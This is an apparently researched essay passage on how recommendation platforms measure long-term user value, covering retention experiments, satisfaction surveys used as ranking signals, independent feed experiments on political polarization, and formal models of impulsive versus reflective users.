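Users who leave can distort the results too. Suppose each group has 1,000 users who normally click on 10 ads a month each, and a new ad format drives away 100 users in the treatment group. If the remaining 900 still click 10 times each, clicks per active user stay the same, but total clicks fall by 10%.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, address this problem at the Chinese technology company Huawei. They estimate clicks per active user and the share of users who remain, then multiply them and add up the results over time:

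change in lifetime value = Σ (clicks × share remaining, treatment) − Σ (clicks × share remaining, control)

The researchers tested the method on real click records from 41,768 users, adding an artificial effect that temporarily raised ad clicks but made users leave faster. On average, the short-term effect was +0.32, the long-term effect per active user was close to zero at 0.02, and the change in lifetime value was −0.70. The simulation shows that a company could check both the short-term and long-term averages and still launch something harmful, but it doesn't show how often real changes cause this pattern, because the researchers built in the departures. The method also has to extrapolate from a test of two weeks or less, so it can miss users who leave for reasons that build up more slowly.

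Users also affect each other. If Facebook sends fewer notifications to 1% of users, their friends stay as active as before, which still gives those users plenty of reason to return. If it sends fewer to everyone, friends may reply less often, and each person has less reason to return. A test on 1% of users can't measure this effect, however long it runs. Hohnhold and colleagues mention a similar limitation with advertisers, who may respond to a change in Google's auction in ways that an experiment on users doesn't capture.

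An experiment can also affect users after it ends. After one 47-day test at Bing, the treatment group continued to behave differently for about three weeks. A group of users who had a very bad experience because of a bug had not fully recovered three months later. If a company reuses the same groups for its next experiment, it can mistake the old effect for a new one, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend randomly reassigning users for each test.

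Even perfectly measured retention wouldn't show whether users are better off, since people also return out of habit. Ad clicks have a similar limit because they also measure behavior, though the Google slides describe learned changes in ad clicking as a measure of quality that comes directly from users, with no proxies. A two-year holdout experiment wouldn't separate habit from benefit, so a company needs other evidence, such as asking people whether their time was well spent.

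## Surveys of satisfaction as a ranking signal

A platform can ask people whether they valued a post. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, wrote that Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people a day, who rated stories from one to five stars by how much they wanted to see them.

Few people would put up with a question after every video, so platforms ask about a small sample of what people see, train a model to predict all the other answers from users' behavior and the content, and add the predictions to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe TikTok's version:

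final score = w₁ · Pr(answer 1) + w₂ · Pr(answer 2) + … + other predictions

TikTok asks users in surveys whether they liked a video or whether it was suitable for the platform. People who object can give a reason, such as violence or spam. A model predicts the chance of each complaint, and giving that prediction a negative weight lowers the ranking of videos likely to draw one. Suppose the weight for "I don't like it" is −2. A video that scores 1.2 on the other predictions and has a 30% chance of that answer ends up at 0.6. It ranks below a video that scores 1.0 and has a 10% chance, which ends up at 0.8. After TikTok launched its model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

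### Few answers, and not from everyone

The Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). This amounts to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

Predictions based on so few answers are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the actual answers. At that correlation, a video whose predicted answer is one standard deviation above average gets actual answers only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Such predictions help little in judging a single video, but they can still improve a feed that picks from hundreds of candidates many times a day.

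Filling in missing survey answers can also help a system learn. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asked people whether they had solved their problem. Most didn't reply, so the developers used the replies they received to predict the rest. Training on the predicted answers gave better results than training on the raw replies.

People who answer also differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform shows 1,000 surveys to heavy users and 1,000 to casual users. Heavy users answer 10% of the time and like 80% of the videos, while casual users answer 2% of the time and like 40%. The platform gets 88 favorable answers out of 120, or 73%, although the true figure for both groups together is 60%. Yu and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, as in the corrections for position bias, but using the chance that a user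 answers:

weight of an answer = 1 / Pr(user answers | survey shown)

Each heavy user's answer now counts as 10 and each casual user's as 50. The favorable share becomes (80 × 10 + 8 × 50) / (100 × 10 + 20 × 50), which is 60%. This estimate is accurate only if the casual users who answer feel the same as those who don't. If annoyed users are more likely to swipe past the question, the estimate will still be too high.

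The wording of survey questions also matters. Workshop participants found that asking users whether a post makes them angry often gets different answers from asking whether it would anger people in general. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time", for example, is a low bar. A 2018 YouTube survey instead offered mostly favorable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

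Platforms could avoid some of these problems by relying on preferences users set themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating such settings as the most robust evidence of what users value, but notes that only a fraction of users adopt them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document in which 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, compared with 35% who left them hidden when that was the default.

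### Valued watch time at YouTube

Ranking by watch time was a problem for YouTube because people sometimes regret what they watch. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys.

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and to explain a high or low rating, Cristos Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post for the site. Only videos rated four or five stars count toward "valued watchtime". A model predicts how everyone else would answer, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

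The post doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would multiply expected watch time by the chance of a high rating. A video with an expected watch time of 300 seconds and a 40% chance of a high rating would score 120, so it would rank below one with 200 seconds and an 80% chance, which would score 160.

Goodrow also revealed that the switch to watch time had immediately cut views by 20%, which YouTube's 2012 announcements had left out. He gave no comparable figure for the effect of surveys, and the 2019 test by Zhao and colleagues compared network designs rather than rankings with and without survey predictions. YouTube still used surveys in its measure of satisfaction in 2025, according to a Search Engine Journal interview with YouTube's Todd Beaupré.

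For subjects such as news and science, human evaluators judge how authoritative a video or channel is, and YouTube can let their judgments overrule surveys and watch time. Goodrow illustrates the limits of satisfaction with a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

### Facebook's two questions

In 2019 Facebook began asking people whether posts were worth their time. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains that staff used the answers to find signs that a link was worthwhile, then combined these with the type of post, who it came from and its engagement. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) announced more surveys and noted that people mostly answer them outside the moment when they react to a post.

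The best public evidence on the "worth your time" survey question comes from a 2020 internal Facebook test that Cunningham and colleagues cite. For 15 days, Facebook included predicted answers to the question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Press reporting reposted by Election Law Blog describes a broader effort to favor worthwhile posts on politics and health. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board decided this effort wasn't enough and told the company to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible.

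Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users were more likely to consider a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Staff trained a model to predict this answer and demoted the posts it flagged. This reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. In a second experiment, staff demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but users didn't open Facebook less often or spend less time on it, and Facebook approved this version.

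The drop in sessions isn't surprising, since people can enjoy posts they consider bad for the world. The drop might also have been temporary. In another Facebook experiment, users whose ranking had fewer quality terms saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. The published account of the "bad for the world" tests doesn't give their length or the size of the drop, so Facebook may have weakened a change that would have led people to use it more in the long run. A company spokesman said Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

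### The 2024 workshop

Cunningham and colleagues give the broadest account of how such signals relate to engagement and retention. They drafted 20 propositions, which 18 participants discussed for eight hours. Their paper separates public evidence from what participants reported about their own platforms. This separation is useful because outsiders can't check the participants' reports, and Cunningham and colleagues favor wider use of these signals.

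| Proposition | Participants' experience | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement increases retention | Long-running comparisons with chronological feeds on several platforms | Several experiments at Facebook and Twitter, mostly measuring time spent or posts seen |
| Ranking by quality often increases retention | Participants generally believed this | Longer comparisons at Facebook and YouTube |
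| Engagement and quality often conflict | Many had found this, especially for political and health posts | Leaked Facebook analyses and studies of social media posts |
| Survey answers usually agree with quality measures | Several platforms had found questions that did | Facebook's 15-day test |
| Using survey predictions helps retention | Some survey models correlated with retention and others did not | None that was clear |

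Based on the first three rows, a company may have to accept a short-term loss to improve retention. Three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

The paper's abstract states that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, but the section on this point offers only the private reports in the last row as evidence. These don't support so strong a claim, because the correlations they describe could arise if people who already like a platform give more favorable survey answers and keep coming back.

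### Retentive Relevance

Meta has since published a survey experiment that reports a retention figure. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize clicks and likes as noisy and sparse. Their survey asks people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They collected separate samples for questions about whether a video was "worth your time" and how well it matched users' interests. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

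A model that used 28 days of past activity and other data, but no survey answers, correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no reliable difference.

However, this answer may depend more on the user than on the video. People who open the app every day can truthfully say they'll be back, whatever they just watched. The answers are useful for ranking only if they show which videos make people more likely to return, and a live test is better evidence of that.

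For the live test, Meta predicted the chance that a user would give a favorable answer about each video and adjusted its score:

- Above 0.76, the video got a fixed boost.
- Below 0.38, it got a penalty that grew as the probability fell.
- In between, its score stayed the same.

Meta set these cutoffs so that the model would be correct for 80% of the videos it boosted and 60% of those it penalized. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000. The margin of error was 0.026%, so the true effect could be close to zero. Complaints improved more clearly, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither the next-day predictions nor the 14-day test shows that users benefit in the longer run.

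Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports much larger gains from the question about matching interests. A model trained on the answers replaced a simpler rule for predicting whether a video matched someone's interests. When the rule predicted a match, it was right 48.3% of the time, while the model was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

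Meta says retention also improved, but doesn't give a figure, the length of the test, or margins of error. Bakhshi and colleagues had found that the same question didn't help predict next-day visits. Both findings could be right, since better matches might bring people back over several weeks, but the published details are too sparse to check this.

### Training directly on questionnaires

Most of these systems train a separate survey model and add its output to the ranking score. Li and colleagues instead train Kuaishou's main ranking model on survey answers as they arrive. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Unlike Meta's survey, this one leaves out people who swiped away at once.

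The main difficulty is that behavioral data can drown out the few survey answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the questionnaires their own small set of parameters and their own branch of the network. If a user was satisfied with one video and dissatisfied with another, the branch learns scores that make the first likely to rank above the second, using the same formula as reward model training for chat models. The main model can use what the branch's parameters have learned, but training on behavior can't overwrite them, and training the branch can't alter the main model's parameters.

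A third part of the training brings users' stated preferences into the main model. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each pair of videos, the loss falls as the main model favors the satisfying video more strongly, measured against how strongly the branch favors it. The full training objective is

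loss = behavior loss + λ₁ · questionnaire loss + λ₂ · alignment loss

where the two λ weights set how much the questionnaires count. Kuaishou tested the method for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two settings:

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
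| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Li and colleagues describe the gains on the core measures as statistically significant but don't report margins of error. The comparison group used the existing model without the extra network, so some of the gain may have come from added capacity, as it did in YouTube's 2019 test. Still, together with Meta's experiment, the result is decent evidence that using survey responses in ranking can slightly improve retention in some systems over a week or two.

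### Ideals, gaming and the short term

People may report ideals that they don't act on. CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* quotes a comparison with food: someone with a bowl of Doritos in front of them will eat the chips and regret it, but if asked beforehand, they will probably request something they can feel better about. A feed based only on such requests might be full of worthy videos that people don't watch.

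Surveys about single items partly avoid this problem because people answer after seeing a particular video, so they report what they thought of it rather than what they plan to watch. Platforms also combine the answers with behavioral data instead of replacing it. Outside researchers have more directly tested feeds based on stated preferences.

Li and colleagues found that viewers who said they were satisfied with a video also behaved more positively toward it, which suggests that their answers weren't just aspirations. Bakhshi and colleagues emphasize that the survey answers they studied overlapped little with engagement, which suggests that the answers add new information. Answers to a useful survey question need to agree with behavior somewhat but not perfectly, since perfect agreement would make them redundant. Meta has also seen people like a post and then ask to see less of the same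 kind.

Random sampling makes surveys harder to game than likes or reports, because people who want to promote a post can't choose to receive a survey about it. But Meta's models for predicting survey answers use predictions of likes and other behavior as inputs, so a trick that raises those predictions can raise the predicted survey answer too, at least until enough disappointed viewers have answered and Meta has retrained the model.

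The platform can also influence the results by choosing which question to ask. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff can try different questions until they find an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

Satisfaction right after a video is also a short-term measure. Asking whether people expect to return covers a longer period, but people can correctly predict that they will return to something they would like to quit. A survey answer reliably predicts a change's long-term effect only if it meets the conditions for a surrogate metric, including that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the answer.

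The tests at TikTok, Meta and Kuaishou didn't measure whether users were better off. Platforms that have tried to measure this rarely found a difference. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a holdout group that went without it for six months. Workshop participants said that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

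Such small average effects can hide larger effects on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. A satisfaction survey might miss that harm, because the person might still give the videos five stars.

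## Independent experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Platforms ran almost all the tests of survey-based ranking themselves, so academics have studied feeds in other ways. Some work without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records or rearranges what a website shows them. Others pay people to change a setting, and still others work with a company but keep control of the analysis.

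### What Twitter's ranking added

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets in February 2023 for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. The users rated all the tweets in random order.

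The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

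If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Users would prefer the tweet from the ranked feed about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

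The participants rated each tweet right after reading it, so the ratings don't show whether their feelings about the other side lasted. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, but the change came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

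Engagement ranking may also favor the user's own side. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter boosted tweets from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants. This estimate is based on only 51 such participants, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

Milli and colleagues also tested a version of the stated-preference ranking that put the less hostile tweet first when a user wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A platform could probably do even better, since it can choose from far more than 20 tweets. However, nobody used either version as a real feed, so it is unknown whether people would have come back to it.

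In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated why a ranking trained on users' behavior would pick posts those users don't want. In the fall of 2024, they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labeled the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking boosted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

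Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less well, and Democrats' replies had a slightly negative correlation with their values. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, much as Facebook once gave a comment 30 times the points of a like. Weighting replies this heavily could plausibly make the feed match people's values less well, but the evidence is 961 reactions from 149 people, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the weights.

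### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Researchers have to vary a feed's ranking to find out whether it changes people. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election campaign, randomly giving some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023).

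People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues report that these users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Chronological order is therefore not a simple fix for the problems with engagement ranking, because it removes the penalties for spam and unreliable sources along with the preference for posts that provoke reactions.

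Despite these changes, surveys over about three months found no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The same collaboration tried showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing reshared posts. Neither changed attitudes, as Guess explained in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Critics later objected that Meta had temporary emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during part of the experiment, and that these affected the ranked feed used for comparison. If the measures left that feed with less untrustworthy content than usual, the experiment would overstate how much ranking normally reduces such content. It could also miss harm that the normal ranking does in quieter months. Users were still randomly assigned, so the result remains good evidence about the ranking Meta used that fall.

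### Turning a ranking on

The Meta experiment turned off a ranking for people who had used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested turning the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study.

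Among those earlier chronological users, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. Users' feelings about the two parties didn't change.

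Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on opinions. The group whose ranking was switched off was about three times as large, so a lack of participants can't explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. X's ranking showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. At the end, 599 participants let the researchers record their feeds. The chronological feeds of those who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who hadn't. If Facebook's ranking had worked similarly, turning it off in 2020 would have come too late to undo its influence.

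The other possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics and got the same results, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, since another platform's ranking might favor other views.

### Reranking hostile posts

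Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts with at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic features, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw on X.

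The study included 1,256 people in the summer of 2024 and changed their feeds for a week, after three days of ordinary use. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it added more hostile posts. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Either result alone could be due to chance, since the margin of error around each almost reaches zero, but together they are more convincing because two separate experiments made opposite changes and found opposite results.

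People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling the calmer feed, but these differences had disappeared by the post-experiment survey. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the experiments were too small to rule out effects a company would care about. For example, people shown more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, twice the rate of their comparison group, and even this difference could have been due to chance.

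Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer and larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and posts with insults or outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

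On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own. In the United States, the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't measurably change. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes, and the overall effect on polarization only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the result needs repeating. The estimates for all five alternatives went in the same direction, which gives the result some support, though they share one comparison group.

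Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues consider these effects small. But for someone who spends 40 minutes a day on Facebook, 22 seconds is about 0.9%, far more than a typical improvement to Kuaishou's algorithms adds. The result for X is more encouraging because it suggests that X's ranking wasn't even maximizing the time users spent on desktop, though the extension couldn't affect their phones.

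### Why the results seem to disagree

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Time or activity | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | About 3 months | Fell substantially | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Rose | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | No detectable change | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
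| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Fell on two platforms, rose on one | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

All of these changes affected what people saw, and most affected how long they stayed. Attitudes changed less often, and never by much. This makes sense because a feed directly controls which posts appear, while people's feelings about a party also come from family, television and years of habit. Opinions about current events are probably less settled, which would explain why X's ranking changed those opinions but not feelings about parties.

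The two experiments that did affect feelings about political parties changed the kind of content most likely to influence those feelings. Switching to chronological order can remove some hostile posts but add other political ones, and the effects may partly cancel out. The effects in the two experiments were also small, about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, so a study that can't detect a change of that size can easily miss a similar effect.

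None of these experiments changed the feed for a whole platform, so they couldn't measure how publishers and politicians adapt to such a change, as they did on Facebook after 2018. If a platform stopped rewarding attacks altogether, even people who never changed a setting might see fewer of them.

### Serving the user and harming others

A feed can serve its users badly, as when Twitter showed people political tweets they didn't want. It can also harm other people, for instance by making users more hostile toward their neighbors. Fixing the first problem doesn't necessarily fix the second. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party will rate them highly, so a feed that follows those ratings will keep showing them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the added news reduced polarization, but people in that group reported worse experiences on the platforms. The two aims don't always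 conflict, though. Ranking constructive posts higher and outrage lower also reduced polarization, without a statistically significant drop in reported experience.

A platform can also harm people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this effect among college students for TikTok and Instagram. Researchers usually measure an app's value to someone by asking how much money they would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By this measure, both apps made students better off. But staying off an app that everyone else uses has its own downsides, such as missing out on what friends are talking about. When the researchers took these downsides into account, both apps made students worse off on average.

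Suppose a student would have to be paid $50 to quit an app alone for a month, but would pay $20 to have everyone on campus, including the student, quit. For the student, being the only one without the app is $50 worse than using it, and using it is $20 worse than a campus without it. The app therefore leaves a student who stays off it $70 worse off than if no one on campus used it, and people use it partly to avoid that loss.

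Bursztyn and colleagues found that large shares of the students who actively used each app would prefer it not to exist. This is a serious problem for retention as a measure of value. These students reasonably keep coming back, since quitting alone would leave them worse off. A company that sees retention rise can't tell from that number whether its app has become better to use or just harder to leave. The finding doesn't show that ranking by engagement is to blame, because an app with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way.

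## Formal models of users whose behavior and interests differ

Experiments can show a gap between what people do and what they want, but they don't explain when to expect one. A formal model can help because the researcher decides what the imaginary user values and can then work out when more engagement makes that user better off.

Suppose a video app has two types of items, X and Y. After each item, a user watches another with probability 0.9 if the item was X and 0.5 if it was Y. The user watches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 items if the app shows only X, and 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 if it shows only Y.

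| Type | Items watched | Value per item | Cost of time per item | Net value of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Engagement favors X five to one, although every item of type X leaves the user slightly worse off.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The example doesn't explain why anyone would keep watching when it leaves them worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain it by modeling each user as an impulsive self and a reflective self that share control. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so any harm comes from its mistaken assumption that people want whatever they keep consuming, rather than from greed.

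The model has four variables:

- *p*, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to go straight on to the next one.
- *q*, or span, is the chance that the reflective self still wants more after an item.
- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, items are worth nothing to the user and still cost W each, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts gives

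expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
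| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform measures only session length, that measure improves steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always gives the user exactly zero benefit.

Session length can't show which variable has changed. Sessions average four items when p is 0 and q is 0.75, and the user's benefit is 8. They also average four items when p is 2/3 and q is 0.5, but the benefit is 2.

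More generally, the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that is best for the user because it is more moreish, or because it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of lessons that one short video could replace. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement is nearly as good for users as maximizing their benefit directly. Moreishness isn't always bad, since a more moreish video may also be a better one.

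Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out whether people keep watching because they want to or because they are hooked. It can survey people after sessions of different lengths, or suggest a break and see how many leave. A break has little effect on someone who still wants to watch, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to reflect and stop.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets a wasted evening, but people can also feel guilty about things that do them good. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate p or q for any real platform, so the model shows how engagement can mislead, but not how often.

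### Automatic choices as training data

The impulsive self may also be more prejudiced than the reflective one. In psychological research, people favor their own group more in snap decisions than in careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) therefore predict, in *Automating Automaticity*, that an algorithm will learn more bias from automatic behavior than from deliberate choices.

To test this, they asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list of 42. Each movie came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices they had left out of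 the training data.

| Advantage of recommendations from the participant's own group | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| In participants' choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| In the algorithm's ranking | About 1 place | 2.7 places |

In a second experiment with 753 white men, the algorithms again favored the participants' own group, by 1.9 places after training on unrushed choices and 3.3 after training on rushed ones. But the men had shown no reliable preference in either condition. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which makes a faint bias easier to detect. It then ranks by small differences in predicted clicks, which can turn a faint bias into a gap of several places in the ranking. However, an algorithm can pick up a chance pattern in its training data and apply it to every ranking, so the second experiment is weaker evidence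 than the first.

The researchers also audited Facebook by recording the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asking them how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. In India, where the audit covered 200 users and compared religion instead of race, the gap was 1.11 places. Facebook's friend suggestions had no detectable bias in either country, and American users said they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

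This pattern fits the prediction, but the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked a different question for friend suggestions, about how familiar the person was. The first lab experiment is the better test because it changed only how rushed people were.

Agan and colleagues propose using survey answers to predict where clicks differ from what users want, and correcting the ranking to account for the difference. A platform could do this without deciding beforehand which groups might face bias.

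### What it costs to steer an algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm is learning from them can try to teach it better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes when this is worth the effort. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self decides whether to start a song, and the impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. The platform earns more from the singer because people listen longer.

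Suppose a calm song is worth 1 to this user and one of the singer's songs is worth 0.8. If the user accepts the singer, the platform keeps recommending the singer. If the user refuses once, the platform learns what kind of user this is and offers calm music from then on. Refusing costs 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on every later occasion. If γ is how much the user values the next occasion relative to the present one, refusing pays when

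γ × value of calm music > value of the singer

so γ has to be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which here means that the user must look more than five interactions ahead. A less patient user gives in, and the platform goes on serving its own interest. If enough users would refuse the singer, however, the platform does best to offer calm music from the start.

A button that signals disinterest can make steering easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. The user can press it and still accept some of the singer's songs, instead of having to refuse them all to show disinterest. If pressing the button reduces the user's utility by 0.1 and the singer keeps the user listening twice as long as calm music does, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

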